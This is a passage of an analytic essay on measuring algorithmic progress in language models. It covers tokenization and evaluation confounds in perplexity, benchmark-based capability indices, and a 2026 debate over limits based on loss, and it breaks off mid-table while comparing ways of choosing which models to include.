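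With an exponent of 1/45, the 31% fall in perplexity is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 71, and the 18% fall to multiplying it by 10. With an exponent of 1/20, the factors are 6.7 and 2.8. If perplexity falls by 10% a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 31% fall would look like three and a half years of progress.

The effect on the estimated rate depends on how many scores are unconverted. If every later model had an unconverted score and no earlier model did, the 71× factor would add 0.47 per year to the rate over nine years. Removing this would lengthen the halving time from 6.6 to 10.6 months. If only one in five later models had an unconverted score, the corrected halving time would be about 7.2 months.

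The lower share is more plausible. Ho and colleagues find that most models on each benchmark have vocabularies of similar size, typically about 268,000 on WikiText-103, so most models on that benchmark evidently predict whole words. Some sub-word models, such as *Megatron-LM*, also have scores converted to per-word perplexity. Ho and colleagues ran their own 25 evaluations with a public testing tool. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that this tool reports perplexity per word, perplexity per byte and bits per byte. If Ho and colleagues used the per-word figure, those 25 scores are comparable with older results. They describe the whole dataset as "token-level" perplexity, but this could still mean per-word perplexity, because the original tokens of these benchmarks are words.

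### The vocabulary-size test

To check whether tokenization affects their result, Ho and colleagues added a term to their preferred equation:

L = γ · log(vocabulary size) + parameter term + data term

The form makes sense for an untrained model, whose loss is exactly the logarithm of its vocabulary size. For trained models, the fit determines the coefficient γ. The new equation gives a median doubling time of 5.5 months, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8 months, compared with 6.1 months without the term. It predicts held-out models about as well as the earlier equation, with a mean squared error of 0.046 to 0.048. Ho and colleagues conclude that differences in tokenization do not substantially change their results, and suggest this is because vocabularies within each benchmark are similar.

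The similarity supports their conclusion in one respect, since a problem that affects few models can't change the estimate much. But it also makes the test weak, because estimating γ requires models with clearly different vocabularies on the same benchmark, and there are few of them. Differences between benchmarks help little, because each benchmark already has its own constants in the fit, which can account for most of the effect. The sub-word models also tend to be later, so a one-time shift in units is hard to distinguish from a period of fast progress.

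A more serious weakness is that vocabulary size is a poor measure of the shift. Replacing Penn Treebank's 10,000 words with BERT's 30,000 sub-words triples the vocabulary, while the same change on WikiText-2 shrinks it only slightly, from 33,000. GPT's 40,000 sub-words outnumber the words in either vocabulary. If γ is positive, the equation predicts that the loss should rise in three of these four cases and barely fall in the fourth. Yet average perplexity over the two texts fell by 31% with one set of sub-words and 18% with the other. On WikiText-103, sub-words replace 268,000 words, so the vocabulary shrinks and the equation predicts a fall. A single coefficient cannot fit both patterns, and the estimate of γ may be near zero even if the shift is large.

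The term also wrongly adjusts scores that have already been converted to per-word perplexity. *Megatron-LM* has a sub-word vocabulary, but its reported perplexity is per word, so the equation would apply an unnecessary correction.

The doubtful figure of 22,000 for the WikiText-2 vocabulary is harmless in the main equation but could matter here. If the true size is 33,000, as *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) also reports, the term is off by about 0.41γ for the affected models, although the constants for WikiText-2 could offset most of that error.

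The result of 5.5 months is compatible with a small tokenization effect but gives little evidence against a larger one. A better check would be to count the tokens each model's tokenizer produces from the test text and convert every score to a per-word basis. This requires the tokenizer but not the model, so it takes little work when the tokenizer is public. For scores that can't be converted, the analyst could add a variable that marks them as per-token, or leave them out and see how much the halving time changes.

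### When a better tokenizer is real progress

Correcting for units should not remove the benefit of better tokenizers. A tokenizer that needs fewer tokens for the same text lets a model process more text with the same compute, and a well-chosen vocabulary may also make the text easier to learn. Both gains are algorithmic progress. Converting perplexity to a per-word or per-byte measure preserves them, because a system that predicts the text better still has a lower total loss. Adding a term for vocabulary size might remove part of them.

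The size of the gain from tokenizers is hard to determine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a factor of 1.68× from the literature, but describes it as highly uncertain and excludes it from the main total of 3,360×. A rougher tally of small-scale gains, which comes to 75.8×, includes a factor of 1.6× for tokenizers.

The 1.68× figure comes from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* by Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), who trained 24 models with 2.6 billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer. They report that using a tokenizer designed for English on text in several languages increases training compute by up to 68%. They calculated this by multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens per word, so it measures the extra compute needed to process the same words, whereas the other gains in such a tally are defined by the extra compute needed to reach the same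 loss.

The choice of tokenizer has little effect on average accuracy on English benchmarks. Ali and colleagues found that average accuracy across their English tasks ranged from 48.7% to 50.8% among the tokenizers, although the gap on one set of science questions was 9 percentage points. They also found that the number of tokens per word in English text depends only weakly on vocabulary size when the tokenizer was made for English, and that a vocabulary of 33,000 may be large enough.

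Even at face value, 1.68× would account for only about 5% of the 22,000× gain on a logarithmic scale. Unconverted scores could cause a much larger error of 10× to 71× for each affected model, assuming an exponent of 1/45.

Perplexity may also miss some of the benefit of a new tokenizer. An 8-billion-parameter model with SuperBPE scored an average of 4.0 percentage points higher across 30 tasks than one with ordinary BPE and the same vocabulary size and training compute. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the team that developed SuperBPE is one of several that found disagreement between bits per byte and task scores. Even if perplexities were converted perfectly, estimates based on them could therefore undervalue a new tokenizer.

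## Checking that the scores were obtained under the same conditions

Two perplexities in the same unit can still differ because testers measured them differently. One tester may let the model see more of the preceding text than another, clean up the text first, or test a model that has already trained on similar articles. Ho and colleagues tried to collect scores from roughly comparable tests, but papers often left out the details needed to check this. How much these differences distort estimates of progress depends mainly on whether they are related to publication date.

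Differences in test conditions that are unrelated to date add noise without biasing the estimate. If they typically shift the loss by 0.1 nats (about 10% in perplexity) in either direction, removing them would reduce the preferred equation's typical error on held-out models from 0.22 nats to about 0.20 and narrow the confidence interval by about a tenth.

Differences in test conditions that grow or shrink over time bias the estimated rate of progress. If a share f of the yearly fall in loss comes from easier test conditions, and the scaling exponents are right, the halving time of 6.6 months from the first section should be 6.6/(1 − f) months. It would be 7.3 months if f is 10% and 13.2 months if f is 50%. Adding more models to the dataset averages out the noise but doesn't remove this bias.

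### How much preceding text the model sees

A transformer can only take a limited number of tokens into account, called its context length, so testers have to cut longer texts into pieces. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a context length of 2,048. The simplest method is to cut the document into two blocks of 2,048 tokens and one of 404, and score each block separately. The model then has to predict the tokens at the start of each block with almost no text before them.

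The alternative is a sliding window, which moves forward by a fixed number of tokens (the stride) and scores only the new ones. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context. A smaller stride gives more context but needs more computation.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, measured both effects. They trained one transformer architecture at several context lengths and scored each version on the WikiText-103 validation articles:

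| Context length | Perplexity, separate blocks | Perplexity, sliding window (stride 1) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 17% |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 6% |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 4% |

Lengthening the context from 128 to 3,072 tokens lowered perplexity by 22% with separate blocks but by only 9% with a sliding window. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the apparent benefit of a longer context therefore came from having fewer block starts. With the sliding window, the models gained almost nothing beyond 1,024 tokens.

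This effect can make a new method look better than it is. ALiBi, one of the two reference models in Ho and colleagues' direct comparisons, uses a method that lets a transformer handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), which introduced the method, found that ALiBi's lower perplexity on longer inputs came largely from avoiding the difficult block starts.

### Whether longer contexts explain part of the trend

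Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, but they made a rough estimate of its effect using two published relations between context and loss. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) fits the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks as the context grows, by about 30% per doubling for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the loss on a token falls as a power law with its position in the context. Combining these relations with approximate context lengths over time, Ho and colleagues estimated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts is 10–60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

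If all of this were due to a change in test conditions, the halving time would be between 7.3 and 16.5 months instead of 6.6. But learning to use a long context is partly an algorithmic achievement, and Ho and colleagues count it as one. A correction should therefore remove only the part that comes solely from how the tester cut the text.

The upper end of the range also looks too high for this dataset. If typical contexts had grown from 128 to 3,072 tokens over nine years, the results of Press and colleagues imply that this growth would account for 26% of the yearly fall in loss when models are evaluated on separate blocks and 10% with a sliding window. WikiText articles also average only about 3,600 words, which limits the benefit of longer contexts.

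Context lengths did not rise steadily either. Press and colleagues' baseline transformer, from 2018, has a context length of 3,072 tokens, while *PIDformer* (2024) trains and tests on WikiText-103 with 256. In the table's experiment, cutting the context from 3,072 to 256 tokens raised sliding-window perplexity by 5%. The change from LSTMs to transformers may even have put later models at a disadvantage, because an LSTM reads a text in order and can carry its memory from one block to the next.

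Context lengths could vary more in newer datasets, because Epoch AI finds that the longest context windows have grown about 30× per year since mid-2023. On WikiText, extending the window beyond the length of an article adds only text from other articles, so longer windows should affect scores more on benchmarks with longer documents.

### The direction of the stride effect

Ho and colleagues put the effect of stride on perplexity at about 10%, citing Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. That page reports that a large version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with separate blocks and 16.44 with a stride of 512. This is a fall of 15%, not 10%, and more than twice the 6% that Press and colleagues found at the same context length, possibly because GPT-2 was not trained on WikiText and relies more on the preceding text to recognize its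 style.

Hugging Face also notes that 19.44 is close to the 19.93 in the original GPT-2 paper. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* points out that this match is misleading, because 19.44 is an average over GPT-2's sub-word tokens, not over words. Two scores can therefore be close even though they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues say that testers moved to larger strides as models grew, to save computation. This would raise the perplexity of later models and make progress look slower than it was. But *Megatron-LM*, which describes one of the largest models of 2019, used a window of 1,024 tokens and moved it forward only 32 at a time, which takes roughly 32 times as much computation as using separate blocks. It is therefore uncertain whether strides grew or shrank over time, if they changed at all.

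Evaluation methods still vary between papers. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) scores WikiText-103 in separate blocks of 4,096 tokens and drops the incomplete last block. *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention* (2026) uses a rolling evaluation with a length of 2,048 and keeps every token. Anyone adding new papers to the dataset should record the context length and stride used for each score.

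### Cleaning the text and adapting during the test

The benchmark texts have oddities that rarely occur elsewhere, such as spaces around punctuation marks and the "unknown" marker, which appeared only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of web text used to train GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore removed as many of these oddities as they could before testing GPT-2. Their procedure is invertible, so they could still calculate the probability of the original text.

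This correction lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. For a final score of 19.93, that is an 11–20% reduction, so Ho and colleagues' figure of about 10% is at the low end. The correction mainly helps models trained on other text, because a model trained on the benchmark's own articles has already learned the oddities. Removing this disadvantage from later models makes their scores more comparable with those of older ones. Correcting the scores of some web-trained models but not others adds noise to a collection, and also adds a drift if the correction became more common over time.

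Some testers also update the model's parameters during the test, training it on each stretch of text after scoring it. This helps the model adjust to the article's subject and wording, but the extra computation does not count as training compute. Ho and colleagues say this adaptation sometimes matters about as much as cleaning the text. They exclude cache and retrieval models, which removes some forms of adaptation, but they do not report whether the remaining forms became more common.

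### Training on the benchmark or on Wikipedia

Early models typically trained only on the Wikipedia articles in the benchmark's training set, while many later ones trained on large collections of web text. Training on the benchmark's own articles gives a model an advantage because the test articles have the same source and format. Web text may contain no Wikipedia articles, other Wikipedia articles, or the test articles themselves.

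*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large training collection drawn from 22 sources, shows how much the choice of training text matters. The team trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, each on a sample of about 40 gigabytes. They removed passages that overlapped with the test texts, so differences between the models should mostly reflect training on text similar to the tests, not memorization.

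| Training text | WikiText perplexity | Bits per byte on a separate Wikipedia test |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (includes Wikipedia, books and papers) | 5.59 | 0.90 |
| CC-100 (filtered web pages) | 8.27 | 1.18 |
| Common Crawl (unfiltered web pages) | 11.75 | 1.03 |

The model trained on the Pile has a 32% lower perplexity on WikiText than the one trained on CC-100. If algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by 10% per year, this difference equals almost four years of progress. The Pile model's perplexity is also 52% lower than that of the model trained on unfiltered web text. Filtering may have improved the CC-100 model's score, because the dataset's creators filtered it with a language model trained on Wikipedia.

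Better training data can be real algorithmic progress, but much of this gain may be specific to the test. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the Pile model's perplexity was slightly worse than the CC-100 model's (12.78 against 11.78). Rankings differ even between the two Wikipedia tests, since CC-100 does better than unfiltered web pages on WikiText but worse on the other. WikiText includes only highly rated articles, which may explain part of the difference.

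Web-trained models therefore probably looked worse than they should have at first, and better once developers began to include Wikipedia in the training data. Ho and colleagues give GPT-2 as an example. Such models make progress look too slow up to their release and too fast afterwards.

### Refitting by training overlap

For the published version of the paper, Ho and colleagues checked which benchmark text each model had trained on. They found that 85% of the models had trained on the training articles only, about 13% on both the training and test articles, and about 2% on neither. The 13% are the most worrying, because a model can memorize text it trained on and so get a lower perplexity without better algorithms.

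So few models trained on neither that the missing Wikipedia text can't have changed the overall rate much. But the 85% figure seems to conflict with the paper's statement that most models in the dataset trained on larger collections of text. Both can be true if many developers trained a model first on a large collection and then on the benchmark. Otherwise, the 85% figure is more reliable, because it comes from a check of every model, while the other statement was already in the March 2024 preprint, before the check.

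When Ho and colleagues refitted their equation to the 85% alone, the halving time was 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6), compared with 6.1 months for the full dataset. If memorized test text had made progress look too fast, removing the other 15% should have lengthened the halving time, but it became slightly shorter. The new coefficients imply that algorithmic progress lowers the loss by about 2.9% per year, up from 2.8% with the full dataset.

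This is good evidence that training on the test text is not the main cause of the result, although the wide interval is consistent with a moderate effect. The refit does not address the other inconsistencies. The 85% also still differ in training text, since a model trained only on the benchmark is treated the same as one first trained on a much larger collection. The refit probably removes many of the large web-trained models, which are the most relevant for estimating progress at the frontier.

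### Whether several small drifts could add up

Ho and colleagues argue that inconsistent testing does not substantially undermine their results. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and they consider this much larger than the effect of any plausible yearly change in test conditions.

Changes in testing can't explain the whole trend, because an advantage such as 10% from cleaner text arrives only once, while the trend adds another 10% every year. They could still explain part of it. Over nine years the trend lowers the loss by about 0.95 nats. Three advantages of 10% each, absent at the start of the period and universal by the end, would account for a third of that fall and lengthen the halving time from 6.6 to 9.9 months.

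A more extreme case combines every change that could favor later models. It assumes that testing moved from separate blocks of 128 tokens to a sliding window of 3,072, which lowered the loss by 0.28 nats in the experiment by Press and colleagues. It also assumes that cleaning the text and adapting the model during the test each lowered perplexity by 10%. Together, these changes account for 0.49 nats, about half of the fall in loss, and the corrected halving time is about 14 months.

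This case is unlikely, because it requires every late model to have all the advantages and every early model to have none. If each change affected only one late model in four, the halving time would be 7.6 months. If one late model in five also had an unconverted sub-word score, as in the earlier scenario, the halving time would be about 8.3 months. Larger strides and the weak early scores of web-trained models would shorten it.

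Several small drifts could therefore add a month or two to the halving time, which would still leave it well within the statistical interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Ho and colleagues' own estimate of the effect of context length is the main threat to this argument. At the upper end of that estimate, context length alone would account for 60% of the yearly gain, so the argument holds only if most of that gain counts as algorithmic progress or if the true effect is smaller.

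### Testing old models again

The most direct remedy is to run old and new models through the same test, as Ho and colleagues did for 25 models. The exact settings matter less than using the same ones for every model. *RSQ* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, found that changing the context length shifted the perplexities but left the gaps between methods fairly constant.

Test conditions can differ even when the software is the same. The public tool that Ho and colleagues used cuts text into separate blocks at each model's own context length. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, written by the tool's developers, acknowledges that this method favors models with longer contexts. Based on Press and colleagues' results, a model with a context of 3,072 tokens would have a 7% lower perplexity than one with 512 when tested on separate blocks, but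 only 3% lower with a sliding window. A sliding window would therefore be better for historical comparisons. Testing each model at both its full context length and a common shorter one would also show how much of its advantage comes from using more text.

Retesting is also impossible for models that were never released. The developers of Llama, for instance, had to copy the scores of PaLM and Chinchilla from those models' papers. Even 25 new tests cover only about a tenth of the 231 models with usable data. If most retested models are recent, the dataset may combine new scores from one method with old scores from another, and the change in method would itself make scores drift over time. To detect this, researchers could retest some models that already have published scores and compare the results.

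Changing the evaluation procedure cannot remove what a model learned from the test articles during training. Researchers could instead test the models on text written after they had all finished training. But many older models have closed vocabularies, which would replace every new name with an "unknown" token, so their scores still couldn't be compared with those of later models.

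## Using task benchmarks in place of perplexity

Differences between tokenizers matter much less when a model's score is the share of problems it solves. Newer estimates of algorithmic progress therefore often use task benchmarks, which are sets of exam questions, math problems or programming tasks with checkable answers.

Developers also seldom report perplexities for recent models on Penn Treebank or WikiText. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that they rarely share losses on their own test texts either. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

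Even a complete set of perplexities would not measure all of the progress. After training a model to predict the next token (pretraining), developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. This can make a model far better at math without making it any better at predicting the text of a Wikipedia article.

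Perplexity also favors models whose training data resemble the test text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten fairly easy benchmarks to compare model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The larger gain therefore came from data improvements, which loss on a fixed text measures less fairly than improvements in model design.

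### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The drawback of task benchmarks is that they don't stay useful for long, so no single one can cover a decade as Penn Treebank does. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Developers then stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores had stopped improving, which researchers call saturation.

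*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by joining benchmarks of different difficulty. Its data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The team described each score with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. It is steeper for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions.

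The team fitted all the values of C, D and α together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models scored on both of their benchmarks. These comparisons depend on overlapping scores, so the team kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale, so the team fixed WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

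On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%, so the harder benchmark separates the two models much better.

The combined scale also predicts a result from outside the dataset. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, each model can complete. Capability on the combined scale predicts the logarithm of this length with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

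Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which it updates as new models appear. It has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The estimates of algorithmic progress below come from the 2025 paper and predate these changes.

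### From capability to a rate of progress

To separate algorithms from compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The calculation has two steps.

1. Find k from a family of models that share one training recipe. Since b is the same for all of them, any difference in capability should come from compute. The team had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times more compute adds 0.39 units of capability.
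2. Use this k to calculate b for every other model, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable models of each date. The team left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of another model, because their own training compute understates what they cost. The value of b rose by 0.297 per year.

A rise of Δb reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 per year and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6 per year. Ho and colleagues, using perplexity, found a halving time of 8 months, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 per year.

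The first step addresses a serious weakness of fitting everything at once. Later models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate in a single fit. The first step compares models within a family, where only compute should differ. However, this makes the whole estimate depend on twelve models from one company.

### How much the model family matters

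The result changes greatly with the family that supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving, most capable models | Yearly saving, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which together give the paper's overall range of 1 to 50× per year. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of those with the highest capability, which raises the central estimate to about 9× per year, with a range of 3 to 40×.

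A small change in k has such a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. If capability at the frontier grows by g per year while compute grows by a factor of c, then b rises by g − k · ln c, and the yearly saving is

exp(Δb/k) = exp(g/k)/c

The paper puts g at 0.55. Together with its central values for k and Δb, this implies that compute grew about 4.5× per year. Putting the three values of k into the formula gives savings of 4.7×, 3.5× and 22×, close to the published 5×, 4× and 20×. Almost all of the difference between the families therefore comes from k.

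The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without that family, the average k would be 0.19 and the saving about 4× per year. The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the scatter of b over time and not the error in each k, which is estimated from four models.

Another weakness is that the method uses the same k at every scale of compute and every level of capability. The choice of unit for C doesn't affect the estimated saving, since doubling every value of C doubles both Δb and k. But if the scale is uneven, and one unit near the top represents a smaller real improvement than one unit lower down, the recent rise in b is too large relative to k and the estimated saving is too high.

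### Choosing the benchmarks

The capability scores depend on which benchmarks the index includes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its 38 benchmarks probably lean toward math and reasoning. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions about twice the influence without adding any information.

Developers specialize in different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than expected from its overall capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than expected and Gemini models do better. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise Claude models relative to Gemini models, and could change which models count as the frontier.

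Saturation and faulty questions distort the upper end of the scale. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%. The main equation assumes that scores can reach 100%, which makes the rise from GPT-4's 86.4% to GPT-4.1's 90.2% a gain of 0.37/α units. If the curve levels off at 93% instead, the same rise is a gain of 0.90/α units, 2.4 times as much. Ignoring the ceiling therefore makes recent progress look too slow, though the other benchmarks in the index dilute the effect.

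Such faults are common. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch AI had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### Tuning to the test and changes in prompting

Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they can train a model on similar problems without using the test questions. Some of the skill the model gains will carry over to other work, but the rest improves only the benchmark score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this practice "training on the test task" and argue that it confounds comparisons between models.

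The equations have no term for such tuning. Models in the same family presumably receive similar amounts of it, so it hardly affects k. If tuning has become more common over time, the increase raises b and is mistaken for algorithmic progress. The saving would fall from 6× to 3.8× per year if tuning explained a quarter of the yearly rise in b, and to 2.4× if it explained half.

Prompting can cause a similar drift. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks with a consistent setup but took other scores from outside sources, which often differ in the prompt or in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its attempts. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a difference of only 7 or 8 percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to 0.1 units of capability, which is equivalent to 1.8× more compute. One unusual score has a limited effect because the average model has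 about seven scores, but a general improvement in scaffolds would affect them all.

### Reasoning at run time

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. At its high setting, o1 has a capability of 2.28, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. With the average k, that gap is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 21.

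Part of o1's gain comes from training methods that taught it to reason, which is algorithmic progress. But o1 also uses much more compute on each question, and training compute doesn't include this. If a method halved training compute but multiplied the compute needed for every answer, only the saving would be counted. To avoid this, testers could give all models the same budget of output tokens, or report how the saving changes with the budget.

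The effect on the estimated rate may be large. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but none of the LLaMA models used to find k is one. The team also found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.689 after. If k was 0.168 and compute grew 4.5× per year throughout, the formula above gives a saving of 1.8× per year in the earlier period and 13× in the later one, so the 6× figure could be an average of two very different rates.

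The break is uncertain. When the team ran its detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time. But METR's task lengths show a similar acceleration, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The timing of the acceleration also differed between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which dominated the frontier at the time, and that Anthropic's models had a similar acceleration only in late 2025. A rate based on the frontier therefore partly reflects which company was ahead and when it adopted the new methods.

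### The dispute over perplexity in 2026

Perplexity returned to prominence in November 2026 as a possible basis for limits on AI capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone.

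Perplexity saturates more slowly than task benchmarks, and Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example when forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

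The chart shows loss against release date, not training compute, so this is not a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic progress. If GPT-4o reached the same loss as GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, the curve would be flat even though algorithms had improved greatly. The steep part could come mainly from larger training runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute within a few months.

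The way perplexity was measured may also explain some of the curve's shape. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, and notes that the amount of test text is small. Anthropic published a curve in December, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company uses its own test data and units.

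Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from Anthropic's private version of the ECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks and whose scores don't match Epoch AI's. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports the capability scores, and the blog 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses:

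| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also argues that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behavior, and that companies could easily make their losses look worse than they are. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

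The possibility of cheating matters less for measuring past progress, because developers had strong reasons to make their published perplexities as low as they could. The gains from post-training, which perplexity misses, matter much more. Ivanov estimated their size using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each model's perplexity before post-training, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted ECI scores as a function of perplexity and release date.

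At a fixed perplexity, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points per year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). This was about 52% (interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points per year by which the frontier score rose among models with published weights. The result was similar for web text, code and other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is explained by its choice of code as the test text.

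Ivanov's 52% is a share of benchmark points, and it can't be converted directly into a saving in training compute. Some of the 52% may come from longer reasoning or from tuning to the benchmarks in the index. Models may also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has proposed this as a possible reason why OpenAI's perplexities broke from their earlier trend in 2026 while the ECI did not.

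## Deciding which models to include: frontier models or all published ones

An analyst must also choose which models to include, whether the scores are perplexities or task results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a saving of 6× per year among the most capable models and about 9× among the most efficient ones. In other datasets, changing the selection rule changes the result far more.

### Four samples and what they measure

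An analyst who includes all published models can estimate how much the typical model has improved for a given amount of compute. A sample of only notable models, such as widely cited or widely used ones, tends to favor models that did well for their compute, because good results attract attention.

Frontier models are those with the best scores or the most training compute at the time of their release. The two definitions can include different models, because a very large training run may be too inefficient to produce the best score. Frontier models are suited to forecasting what the most capable systems will do next.

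The last option is to pick a score and find the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date. This shows how quickly an existing capability becomes affordable for smaller companies, or for people who would misuse it. Researchers call the fall in required compute catch-up progress.

The example below shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that ten times more compute always adds 10 points to a model's score, and that eight models appear over two years:

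| Model | Year | Notable | Compute (FLOP) | Score | Score adjusted to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 10^25 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 1 | Yes | 10^24 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 1 | No | 10^23 | 26 | 36 |
| D | 1 | No | 10^22 | 12 | 32 |
| E | 2 | Yes | 10^26 | 63 | 43 |
| F | 2 | Yes | 10^24 | 50 | 50 |
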